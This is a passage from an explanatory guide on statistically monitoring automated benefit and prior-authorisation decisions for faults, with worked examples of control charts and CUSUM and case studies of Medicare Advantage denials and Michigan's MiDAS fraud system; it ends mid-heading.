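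Insurers cut prior authorisations by 11% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to an industry survey reported in Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. Tracking denials per 1,000 members alongside the share of requests denied would help to show whether a rise in that share came from stricter decisions or from a smaller pool of requests. In earlier data, KFF found that insurers with different denial rates refused similar numbers of requests per member, because those that received more requests denied a smaller share.

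### Date of application and date of decision

A cohort defined by week of decision is complete when the week ends. It is useful for detecting a fault in a software release, which affects every decision the new version makes, however long ago the person applied. If the fault is in a new form, it affects only people who applied after the form came out, so a cohort defined by week of application is more useful. But some of those people will still be waiting for a decision, and those who already have one are not typical of the cohort.

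Suppose 1,000 people apply to an agency in one week, and it will eventually approve 880 and refuse 120. It completes 90% of the approvals within a week but only 40% of the refusals, because staff ask for more documents before they refuse anyone. After a week it has approved 792 people and refused 48, a denial rate of 5.7%. The rate then rises to 12% as the agency decides the remaining cases. On a chart by week of application, the newest cohort's denial rate will therefore always look too low, which can hide a real rise in refusals. If refusals came faster than approvals, the newest cohort's rate would always look too high.

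The agency should instead compare cohorts at the same age, setting the 5.7% against earlier cohorts' rates one week after application. It can reconstruct those rates only if it recorded the date of every event. This comparison also fails when the speed of decisions changes. From January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers had to answer standard requests within 7 days instead of 14. If they now issue refusals sooner, a 2026 cohort will have a higher refusal rate at one week than a 2025 cohort, even if the final rates are equal.

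Grouping cases by decision date can also mislead, because the mix of cases can change from week to week. An agency that spends a week clearing old and difficult claims will report more refusals for that week.

Appeals take longer still to accumulate, so a low appeal rate among last week's refusals is no evidence that the decisions were sound.

### Cohorts that follow the path of the fault

A fault affects only the cases that pass through the faulty part, so an agency should group its cases by software version, form, data feed and contractor, as well as by age, sex or disability.

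Suppose the example agency monitors only five age bands of 400 cases a day each, and the 100 daily cases from the faulty data source are spread evenly across them. Each band then has 20 affected cases, and its denial rate rises from 12% to 12.9%, so no band stands out. If the agency also grouped cases by data source, it would see the denial rate for the faulty source rise from 12% to 29.6%.

How visible a fault is depends on both the size of the cohort and how much of it the fault affects. Let N be the number of cases in the cohort, n the number affected, p the baseline denial rate and d the rise in the denial rate among affected cases. The expected excess of denials, measured in standard deviations, is

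excess = n × d / √(N × p × (1 − p))

In the example, p is 0.12 and d is 0.176.

| Cohort | Cases a day | Affected cases | Denial rate with the fault | Excess in one day (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 2,000 | 100 | 12.9% | 1.2 |
| One age band | 400 | 20 | 12.9% | 0.5 |
| Faulty data source | 100 | 100 | 29.6% | 5.4 |
| Faulty data source, one age band | 20 | 20 | 29.6% | 2.4 |

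A fault is harder to detect in a cohort that is too broad, because the unaffected cases add random variation but no excess denials. Narrowing the cohort too far leaves out affected cases. The last two rows have the same denial rate, but with only 20 cases a day it is harder to distinguish from chance. The agency could pool five days of the narrow cohort to get back to 100 cases and 5.4 standard deviations, but the wrong refusals would continue for four more days.

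Success rates for small cohorts are unreliable because a single outcome can change them substantially. Select Health, an insurer that publishes counts as well as percentages, reports that 97% of appeals succeeded under one Medicare contract (147 of 152, *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*) and 88% under another (7 of 8, *2025 MEDICARE-H2246 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*). If one more of those eight appeals had failed, the second rate would have been 75%.

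Nobody knows in advance which cohort the next fault will affect, and there are many candidates. Ten recorded features with five values each give 50 cohorts, and combining the features in pairs adds another 1,125. Software can search them all, but checking more cohorts produces more false alarms. A sensible starting list includes each feature on its own and the few pairs that staff have a reason to suspect, such as a new software version combined with an old form.

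The list should include a cohort for records with missing values. When a data feed breaks, the field it supplies may go blank. An analyst who drops incomplete records would then discard the cases the fault affected.

Grouping people by age, sex or disability is still necessary because some faults affect particular demographic groups, as the age bias in Bone and colleagues' hiring experiment did. Other relevant groups share a circumstance that standard demographic categories don't cover, such as living in a nursing home.

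### What totals hide in Medicare Advantage

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published two studies of requests for care after a hospital stay. Both used June 2024 data for 19 Medicare Advantage organisations, which together covered 86% of the people enrolled in such plans.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. The organisations denied 12% of requests overall, with individual organisations' rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. They denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. These percentages imply that residents made only about 3% of requests, though rounding makes this a loose estimate. Denying residents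 at the same rate as everyone else would have lowered the overall rate by just one percentage point, so someone who watched only that rate could easily have missed that residents were denied nearly four times as often.

One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests. It is a UnitedHealth subsidiary that other insurers also use. It denied 14% of the requests it reviewed, while organisations that reviewed requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of all denials, and the organisations overturned 95% of those appealed denials.

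The other study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive services. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, and inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. The rates by insurer come from Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, and the overall rates come from TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

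| Organisation | Long-term hospital requests denied | Rehabilitation requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| CVS Health | 80% | 51% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
| UnitedHealth Group | 71% | 66% |
| The other 16 combined | 42% | 41% |
| All 19 | 65% | 54% |

The ranking depends on the service. Among the three biggest insurers, CVS Health denied the largest share of long-term hospital requests and the smallest share of rehabilitation requests. Combining the two services would have hidden this. Highmark Health, a smaller insurer, denied 73% of long-term hospital requests but received only 63 of them, according to TechTarget. With so few requests, chance alone could plausibly have produced a rate anywhere from about 62% to 84% that month.

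On appeal, the organisations overturned 36% of the long-term hospital denials and 43% of the rehabilitation denials. For rehabilitation, the overturn rate ranged from 14% at one organisation to 86% at another.

Medicare Advantage insurers deny less than 8% of requests across all services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Requests for these two services barely affect that rate. *OIG Report Highlights Concerns With IRF Denials, Overturns by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Dehoff, 2026) reports that the 19 organisations received about 22,600 such requests in the month and denied about 12,600. Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole decide about 4.4 million requests a month. If the 19 organisations had denied all 22,600, the national denial rate would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

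### Whether an algorithm caused the differences

These patterns do not identify an algorithm as the cause, because appeals nearly always succeeded whether or not naviHealth had issued the denial. LeadingAge argues that the high overturn rate shows that the algorithm naviHealth uses in its decisions gets them wrong. The organisations did overturn 97% of naviHealth's skilled nursing denials on appeal, but they overturned 95% overall, so they must also have overturned most of everyone else's (about 92%, if people appealed them equally often).

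The gap between naviHealth's 14% and the 11% for in-house review could come from software, a different case mix, or stricter policies at the insurers that hire naviHealth. The inspector general suggests that overturn rates may differ because a contractor follows different procedures from the insurer or reads Medicare's coverage rules differently. Some insurers said they refused nursing-home residents because these patients could get therapy in the home where they already lived, and others said that severe cognitive impairment would keep some of them from benefiting from daily sessions. A policy of refusing residents for these reasons might be unlawful or unwise, but staff could apply it without software.

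AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the studies mixed medical refusals with administrative ones, such as those for missing documents or out-of-network providers. It added that many denials are overturned because a doctor's office later sends the missing information. If most of the overturned denials had a reason code for missing documents, that would support AHIP's explanation, and the next step would be to find out whether the documents were really missing or the system had failed to read them.

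The HHS inspector general plans to review a sample of case files. It has also asked CMS to regularly collect data on each request, including the service type and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and the inspector general still lists the recommendation as unimplemented. The draft data collection would include the service type, but its yes-or-no question about vendors would not distinguish naviHealth from its competitors. A bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they denied with the help of technology such as artificial intelligence. A House committee approved the bill in July 2026, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

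An internal audit helps only if it covers decisions, because a well-written policy can still produce wrong refusals if software applies it to the wrong people. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that a review UnitedHealth published in November 2026 examined how the company develops its medical policies but not how it applies them to patients.

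### When the total moves and no cohort does

A total can change sharply while the rate in every cohort stays the same. For example, an insurer might deny 12% of skilled nursing requests and 54% of rehabilitation requests, the average rates in the inspector general's studies.

| Month | Skilled nursing | Rehabilitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108 of 900 (12%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) |
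| February | 84 of 700 (12%) | 162 of 300 (54%) | 246 of 1,000 (24.6%) |

The insurer treated each kind of request as before, but it received more of the kind it usually refuses. This is a mild form of Simpson's paradox. In the strict form, the overall rate moves in the opposite direction from the rate in every cohort. If the insurer had denied 11% of one kind and 50% of the other in February, both rates would have fallen, but the overall denial rate would still have risen to 22.7%.

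The opposite case is more dangerous for monitoring, because a steady total can hide a fault. Suppose that in March the insurer receives 950 requests for skilled nursing and 50 for rehabilitation. It denies 27 of the rehabilitation requests, which is the usual 54%, but a fault raises its skilled nursing denials to 135, or 14.2%. The total is 162 denials in 1,000 requests, the same as in January, although the fault has added 21 denials.

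Analysts correct for case mix by applying each month's cohort rates to a fixed mix of cases. If w is a cohort's share of cases in a normal period and r is its denial rate in the current month,

standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

With January's mix of 90% and 10%, the standardised rate for February is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 54%, or 16.2%, so the apparent rise disappears. For March it is 0.9 × 14.2% + 0.1 × 54%, or 18.2%, which reveals the hidden rise.

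This correction can hide a fault if the automated system assigns cases to the cohorts. Suppose the 200 additional rehabilitation requests in February were skilled nursing requests that a new software version had misfiled, and that the insurer refused them at the rehabilitation rate. The fault would have caused all 84 extra denials, but both cohort rates would be unchanged and the standardised rate would stay at 16.2%. Analysts should therefore define the cohorts by features fixed before the system processes the case, such as the service code the doctor entered. They should also track the size of each cohort and investigate any large change, such as a jump from 100 to 300 requests in a month.

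### What insurers now have to publish

A 2024 federal rule requires insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal marketplace for individual health plans to publish prior authorisation figures every year. They must report the percentages of requests they approved, denied and approved after appeal, and their average and median response times. The figures combine all medical services except drugs. The first set, for 2025, was due by 31 March 2026.

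In August 2026, KFF analysed figures from 14 large insurers. On average, they denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 18% in the federal marketplace. Rates varied widely among insurers in each market, and ranged from 3% to 25% in the federal marketplace. UnitedHealth denied 17% in Medicare Advantage, 11% in Medicaid and 21% in the marketplace. We can't tell from these figures whether UnitedHealth was stricter in some markets than in others or received different requests.

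Most insurers published no counts, so KFF had to weight their rates by enrolment, which can give a different average from the share of all requests denied. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One receives 9,000 requests and denies 5%, or 450, and the other receives 3,000 and denies 17%, or 510. Weighting by members gives an average of 11%, but together they denied 960 of 12,000 requests, or 8%. Weighting may therefore explain part of the difference between the 12% for Medicare Advantage in 2025 and the less than 8% KFF calculated from counts for 2024. The two analyses also cover different years and sets of insurers.

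People outside the insurer can't tell a pattern from chance without counts. An insurer that reports that 0% of appeals succeeded may have rejected 1,000 appeals or received none. If the figures aren't also broken down by service type, a fault in one service can't be seen in the total, as in the federal appeal figures.

A long reporting period hides even more. Suppose the example agency published an annual denial rate and its fault lasted 30 days. The fault would add 528 wrong refusals to 730,000 decisions and raise the annual rate from 12% to 12.07%, which the agency would still publish as 12%.

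CMS has proposed a rule, summarised in CMS (2026), that would make insurers publish the number of requests they approved and denied as well as the percentages. That would help readers judge small samples and combine data from different insurers correctly, but insurers would still not have to break the figures down by service. CMS's *Prior Authorization API* still described the rule as a proposal in September.

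In 2025, Massachusetts required insurers in its private market to submit counts for each category of service. It then banned prior authorisation for many services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved. The state could not have told from an annual total which services insurers nearly always approved.

### Missing characteristics and privacy

Records often lack ethnicity, disability and similar characteristics because the agency never asked or people declined to answer. People who decline may differ from those who answer, so the agency should keep "not stated" as a separate cohort. It can also estimate a characteristic from names and addresses, but mistakes in the estimates make real gaps look smaller. For example, if two groups are the same size and 20% of each is assigned to the other, a true gap of 10 percentage points in their denial rates appears as 6 points.

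Detailed records also create a privacy risk, because a narrow cohort can identify a person even without a name, such as the only claimant over 95 in a small town. When commenters asked for public access to the new Medicare Advantage data, CMS replied that it would consider ways to publish them while protecting patients' privacy. An agency can store personal characteristics separately from case files, limit who can link the two, and leave small cohorts out of what it publishes. It should still monitor those cohorts internally, because a fault may affect only a few people each day.

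## Setting an alarm on the denial rate

Once an agency records outcomes by cohort, it can calculate each cohort's daily denial rate. It then needs a rule that raises an alarm for investigation when a day's rate exceeds a baseline by more than a set threshold. Before using the rule, the agency should work out how often the rule will raise a false alarm and how long it will take to detect a fault of a given size.

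### Estimating the baseline

The usual baseline is the denial rate over a past period that the agency believes was free of faults. The example agency decides 60,000 cases a month, so a one-month baseline has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 60,000), or 0.13 percentage points. A cohort of 100 cases a day has only 3,000 cases in a month, and its standard error is 0.59 points. A longer period reduces this error but is more likely to include decisions made under old rules.

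Denial rates also vary with the time of year. Suppose an agency denies 12% of cases for most of the year and 13% every January, when many seasonal workers apply. That rise is larger than the 0.88 points that the fault in the running example adds to the overall rate, so the baseline for January should come from earlier Januaries. Similarly, if denial rates differ between Mondays and Fridays, each day's baseline should come from the same day in earlier weeks. A new system has no earlier Januaries, so its alarms will be less reliable in the first year.

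### A daily control chart

The simplest alarm is the control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s to monitor factory output. For proportions such as a denial rate, the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the baseline:

upper limit = p₀ + 3 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Here p₀ is the baseline and n is the number of cases decided that day. For the whole system, p₀ is 12% and n is 2,000, so one standard deviation is 0.73 points and the limit is 14.2%, or 284 denials. If nothing is wrong, the count will reach that limit on about one day in 740.

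The fault raises the average denial rate to 12.88%, or 257.6 denials a day. That is 1.2 standard deviations above the baseline and well below the alarm limit. The chart will raise an alarm on only about 4% of days, when ordinary denials are high enough by chance to push the total over the limit. The first alarm takes 27 days on average, and in that time the system wrongly refuses about 480 people.

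For the cohort with the faulty data source, n is 100 and one standard deviation is 3.25 points. The limit is 21.7%, so 22 denials raise an alarm. The fault increases the average to 29.6 denials, 5.4 standard deviations above the baseline, so the alarm almost always comes on the first day. The fault guarantees 20 denials, so the chart misses it only if the system denies fewer than two of the other 80 cases, which happens on about one day in 2,300.

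The limit of three standard deviations relies on the bell curve, which is a poor guide for small counts. The exact chance of at least c denials comes from the binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ c) = sum, for x from c to n, of C(n, x) × p₀ˣ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ˣ

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x cases from n. With n = 100 and p₀ = 0.12, the chance of 22 or more denials is 0.34%, or one fault-free day in about 290, two and a half times the rate given by the bell curve. Raising the threshold to 23 reduces false alarms to one day in 660, and the chart still misses the fault on only one day in about 390. The first-day alarm in the example therefore doesn't depend on the approximation. A fault-free day with 30 or more denials would occur about once in 800,000 days.

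A control chart should have a lower limit as well. An unexpected fall in denials may mean that a check has stopped working, and people who receive money in error may later have to repay it.

### Adding up small departures

A daily chart ignores yesterday, so a rate that stays slightly too high for weeks may never cross its limit. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the departures. The agency first expresses each day's count in standard deviations:

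z_t = (denials on day t − n × p₀) / √(n × p₀ × (1 − p₀))

It then updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running total, S_t, exceeds a threshold h. The agency subtracts an allowance k from the total every day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. A common choice for k is half the rise that the agency wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. The total never falls below zero, because a few weeks of low denial rates could otherwise make it negative enough to hide a later fault.

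The table shows eight possible days after the fault begins, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The baseline is 240 denials a day and the standard deviation is 14.53.

| Day | Denials | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 266 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 243 | 0.21 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 261 | 1.44 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 270 | 2.06 | 4.04 |
| 6 | 249 | 0.62 | 4.16 |
| 7 | 258 | 1.24 | 4.89 |
| 8 | 259 | 1.31 | 5.70 |

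The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 8, although no single day comes near the control chart's limit of 284. Eight days is close to the average delay for a fault of this size. A higher h reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, and a standard approximation gives these averages for the example.

| h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the fault | Wrong refusals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
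| 3 | 120 | 4.9 | 86 |
| 4 | 340 | 6.3 | 110 |
| 5 | 930 | 7.7 | 135 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 9.1 | 160 |

Each step up in h makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and adds only 1.4 days to the detection time. With h = 5, the CUSUM has fewer false alarms than the daily chart and detects the fault more than three times as fast. The daily chart is still worth keeping because it reacts at once to a very large jump.

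These averages assume that the agency knows the baseline exactly. If it estimated the baseline from 30 days of data and the estimate is one standard error too low, the average time between false alarms falls from 930 days to about 220. With a full year of data, an estimate that is one standard error too low would reduce the average only to about 610 days.

### Checking after every case

The agency might want to check its figures more than once a day, since every hour adds wrong refusals. But with an ordinary statistical test, each check is another chance for a false alarm. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 19% of the time if someone checks it at ten points while the data come in. A sequential test controls the rate of false alarms no matter how often someone checks it.

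One kind of sequential test works like a bet against the baseline. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each case in the cohort before the system decides it, at odds that would be fair if the true denial rate were the baseline 12%. The gambler suspects the rate is closer to 20%, and bets so that a denial multiplies the money by 0.20 / 0.12, or 1.67, and an approval multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.88, or 0.91. If the baseline is right, the average multiplier is 0.12 × 1.67 + 0.88 × 0.91 = 1, so the gambler cannot make money on average.

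The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game of this kind, the chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting money is at most 1 in 100. An agency can therefore recalculate the money after every case and raise an alarm when it reaches £100. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. In the affected cohort, where the true denial rate is now 29.6%, the money typically reaches £100 after about 55 cases, around the middle of the first day. By then there have been about ten wrong refusals.

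One practical difficulty is that the gambler loses money while nothing is wrong. After ten fault-free days, the £1 has typically shrunk to less than a billionth of a pound, and the gambler has to win back that loss before a fault that starts on day 11 can trigger an alarm. The agency can avoid this by placing a new £1 bet every morning and adding up the money in all the bets. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches £1,000, false alarms will be at least 1,000 days apart on average, and the fault in the cohort will still typically trigger an alarm on its first day, after about 82 cases.

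Second, the gambler has to guess how large the rise will be. A bet based on a 20% denial rate loses money if the true rate is 12.88%, so it would miss the fault in the system-wide figures. Splitting the stake among several guesses solves this, though the alarm comes somewhat later. Neither remedy helps if the baseline is wrong, because the game is then no longer fair.

### Changes that mislead an alarm

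The formulas so far assume that cases are independent, but decisions can be correlated even when there is no fault. An office may process a batch of similar claims on the same day, or a large employer may lay off its staff. Suppose the correlation ρ between cases decided on the same day is only 0.001. With 2,000 cases a day, the design effect is about 3, so the true standard deviation is 25 denials instead of 14.5. The daily chart would then raise a false alarm about every 24 days instead of every two years. The agency should set the limits using the standard deviation of its past daily counts. This makes detection slower, and with a standard deviation of 25, the CUSUM with h = 5 needs about 19 days to detect the fault.

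A policy change can legitimately move the denial rate. Suppose a legislature tightens an income limit, and analysts expect the denial rate to rise from 12% to 14%. The agency should record the date of the change and use 14% as the baseline from that day. A rate of 16% would then be suspicious, and so would a rate that stays at 12%, because it may mean that nobody has updated the program.

If the fault was already present when the agency collected its baseline data, the baseline includes the fault's effect and the alarm does not detect it. Suppose the agency starts monitoring the cohort after the data source has failed. It estimates a baseline of 29.6%, and a chart with limits of 15.9% and 43.3% shows nothing unusual. The first alarm would come when somebody repaired the data source and the rate fell to 12%. Robodebt had this problem in principle, because its averaging rule was wrong from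 the start. An agency can compare a new system's rate with its predecessor's or with the rate for decisions that staff make by hand, though these may contain faults of their own.

An alarm that keeps updating its baseline can miss slow drift. Suppose the denial rate rises by 0.01 points a day, and the agency uses the average of the previous 30 days as its baseline. Each day's rate is only about 0.16 points above the baseline, or a fifth of a standard deviation. After a year, the rate has risen from 12% to 15.65% and the agency refuses 73 more people a day, yet the daily chart has probably raised at most one or two alarms, each resembling an isolated bad day. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would detect the same drift within about two months. An agency that needs a moving baseline to account for seasonal changes should also run a second chart with a fixed one.

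### Adjusting for the mix of cases

Hospitals that monitor deaths after surgery have long had to deal with changes in case mix. A surgeon who accepts very sick patients will lose more of them than an equally skilled colleague who operates on healthier people. Risk-adjusted charts replace the common baseline with each patient's predicted risk of death, based on features such as age and diagnosis.

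The same method works for denials. If pᵢ is the predicted chance that the system will deny case i, the departure for a period is

z = (denials − sum of pᵢ) / √(sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ))

The insurer in the previous section normally denies 12% of skilled nursing requests and 54% of rehabilitation requests. In February, it received 700 skilled nursing requests and 300 rehabilitation requests, so the expected number of denials was 84 + 162, or 246. It denied exactly 246, so z is 0 even though the total denial rate had jumped. In March, it received 950 and 50, with 141 expected denials and 162 actual ones. The standard deviation is 10.6, so z is 2.0. The standardised rate had already revealed this hidden rise, but chance alone would produce a rise of that size in about one month in 40, so the insurer would be wise to investigate but couldn't yet rule out chance.

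Hospitals also use a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which updates after each operation. In a version designed to detect a doubling in the odds of death, a death adds ln(2 / (1 + p)) to the total and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p), where p is the patient's predicted risk. A death adds 0.67 if the patient's risk was 2%, but only 0.36 if it was 40%, because the death was less surprising. A survival subtracts 0.02 at 2% risk and 0.34 at 40%. An agency can use the same formulas with denials in place of deaths.

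Like the cohort definitions, the predictions must not use anything that the fault could have changed. If they use the misread incomes in the running example, wrongly refused applicants will appear to have incomes that justify refusal, and the excess will disappear from the chart. The predictions also reproduce patterns in past decisions. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 40% of skilled nursing requests from nursing-home residents, so a model fitted to those decisions would make 40% the expected rate.

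### Comparing versions during a release

When a change comes from new software, the agency can often avoid relying on a historical baseline. In a staged release, it sends a random share of cases to the new version while the old version decides the rest. Both versions then face the same season, policies and case mix, and the old version's rate serves as the baseline. The difference between them, in standard deviations, is

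z = (r_new − r_old) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n_new + 1/n_old))

where r is each version's denial rate, n is the number of cases it decided and p is the rate for both together. The assignment has to be random. If the new version starts with simple claims because they seem safer, its denial rate will be lower for that reason alone.

Suppose the faulty component arrives with a new version that handles a tenth of the cases, so it produces 1.76 wrong refusals a day instead of 17.6. Comparing the two versions across all cases shows a difference of three standard deviations after about 68 days and 120 wrong refusals. Comparing them only within the affected data source takes three or four days and six or seven wrong refusals, although counts this small require an exact test. A full release with an alarm on that cohort would have detected the fault on the first day, but would have wrongly refused about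 18 people instead of six or seven.

The agency can do better still by running the new version in the background on cases that the old version decides. Each case then gets two results, and any difference between them can come only from the software. On the first day, staff would find about 18 cases that the old version approved and the new one would have refused, all from one data source, and nobody would have lost any money. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, such as a broken data feed.

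### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's experience shows that the people in charge can fail to investigate even an obvious rise in adverse decisions. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) reports that the agency cut roughly a third of its staff around the same time. The software replaced a 30-year-old mainframe and also searched claims from as far back as 2007 for fraud.

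MiDAS compared claimants' records with the earnings that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, the software spread the quarter's pay equally over 13 weeks, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Robodebt's income averaging made the same mistake. Metro Times describes a woman who started a job on 14 February 2014. The software spread her pay over the whole quarter, so she appeared to have been earning since 1 January, when she was still unemployed. The state demanded that she repay about $2,200 in benefits and pay $9,000 in penalties, but a judge dismissed the claim.

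The agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. In the case study *Automated Stategraft*, law professor Kohl notes that many people never received their fraud notices because the agency used old addresses. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds without going to court. A person had 30 days to appeal.

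Missing data was another shared cause. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation, reports evidence that some records from the old mainframe were lost in the move to MiDAS. The software also could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate filing system. One man truthfully told the agency in 2013 that he had quit his job, and the agency refused him benefits for that reason, but MiDAS later issued a fraud finding against him. In another case, the software overlooked a claimant's failure to register for work, and the agency paid him for months before accusing him of fraud. A lower limit on the denial rate is meant to catch errors like the second, which first appear as payments that should have been refused.

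Kruth reports in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* that the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Weekly findings rose from about 100 to 500. If findings were independent, the standard deviation of the weekly count would be about 10, so the rise was about 40 standard deviations. Even if clustering made the standard deviation five times as large, the rise would still be 8 standard deviations. Any of the charts described above would have raised an alarm within weeks of findings reaching that level. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, noticed the rise without a chart around the time the system launched.

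### A rise that looked like success

The agency's leaders had reasons to expect more findings. State auditors had earlier found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, according to the federal court document *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). Searching six years of old claims would also temporarily raise the number of findings, even if the software worked perfectly. When the numbers rose, the agency declared the project a huge success that had uncovered fraud it had previously missed (Charette, 2018, *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*).

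The penalties also brought in money, though accounts of the scandal exaggerate how fast. Charette writes that the agency's funds grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year, and Kohl repeats the figures. Official balances in Gielczyk's *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (2019), a briefing from the legislature's fiscal analysts, show that the fund grew over a longer period, starting before MiDAS. The fund's accounts close on 30 September, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audited Financial Statements* (2025), so the 2013 balance dates from just before the launch.

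| Year to 30 September | Revenue | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $16.7 million | $3.1 million |
| 2012 | $18.5 million | $10.3 million |
| 2013 | $26.7 million | $35.1 million |
| 2014 | $29.4 million | $63.5 million |
| 2015 | $47.7 million | $110.0 million |
| 2016 | $61.0 million | $159.5 million |

Revenue rose by only 10% in the first year of MiDAS, while fraud findings multiplied. Penalties take time to collect, so an alarm on revenue would have gone off much later than one on fraud findings. Part of the revenue came from employers, and Gielczyk notes that nobody knows how much came from people wrongly accused of fraud.

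The appeals gave better evidence of a fault. On 29 April 2014, seven months after the launch, a judge dismissed a fraud finding and attributed it to a glitch in MiDAS. Other judges made similar rulings that summer. A consultant's report in May 2014 noted that claims transferred from the old mainframe often lacked their source documents. The agency could have tested whether the transfer was to blame by comparing how often its findings survived appeal for transferred claims and for other claims. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

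The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 15 months after the April ruling. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The final review found lower rates than the 93% that Kohl applies to all of the more than 60,000 findings from the period. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that staff had helped make. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 further cases, about 7% of the total.

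The agency said that most of the reversed cases involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Its own earlier figures make that hard to accept in full. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals so far that year, all in cases with staff involvement, to averaging wages over a quarter. Averaged wages don't show which weeks a person worked, so they can't establish an overpayment. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

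### Deciding in advance what would be suspicious

Michigan's officials already knew that fraud findings had risen, and they welcomed the rise, so an alarm on the number alone would not have helped. To make it useful, they needed to write down before the launch how large a rise they expected and what result would make them doubt the software. They might have predicted that findings would double while the software worked through old claims and then fall back, and that judges would uphold at least 90% of the findings people appealed. At 500 findings a week, the first prediction would have failed almost immediately, and officials could have tested the second by the summer of 2014 by counting the judges' rulings.

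The state had some data on which to base such a forecast. When legislators considered buying the software, their fiscal analysts noted that fraud accounted for about 0.7% of the benefits paid in 2009, or $25.9 million, according to Metro Times. Dividing a figure like that by the average overpayment would have given a rough upper limit on yearly fraud cases. A written forecast would have made it harder for the agency's leaders to present a fivefold rise as an achievement, though it would not have forced them to stop.

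Michigan replaced its old unemployment system with MiUI on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) describes MiUI as part of an effort to automate routine procedures. Claimants now confirm their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks, so the old denial rates are no longer a safe baseline. Suppose that in one fortnight, 120 of 1,000 claimants are ineligible for one of the two weeks. The agency would refuse all or part of 120 out of 1,000 confirmations under the old schedule, or 12%, and 120 out of 2,000 under the new one, or 6%. If a fault then doubled the refusals, the rate would return to 12%, and an alarm based on the old rate would miss it.

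## Searching many cohorts for the one that has gone wrong

Some faults affect a combination of features that nobody thought to monitor. Suppose the example agency's 2,000 daily cases are split evenly among five scanners and also among five age bands, so each scanner and each band accounts for 400. Scanner C starts to misread a document that mostly older applicants send. People over 60 whose forms go through scanner C make up 80 cases a day. The system usually denies nine or ten of them and now denies 24, which is 5 standard deviations above the baseline. But the denial rate for scanner C as a whole rises only from 12% to 15.5%, and so does the rate for everyone over 60. Both are about 2.2 standard deviations above the baseline, so a chart with a limit of three would flag neither.

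Software can check every such combination, at the cost of more false alarms.

### How false alarms multiply

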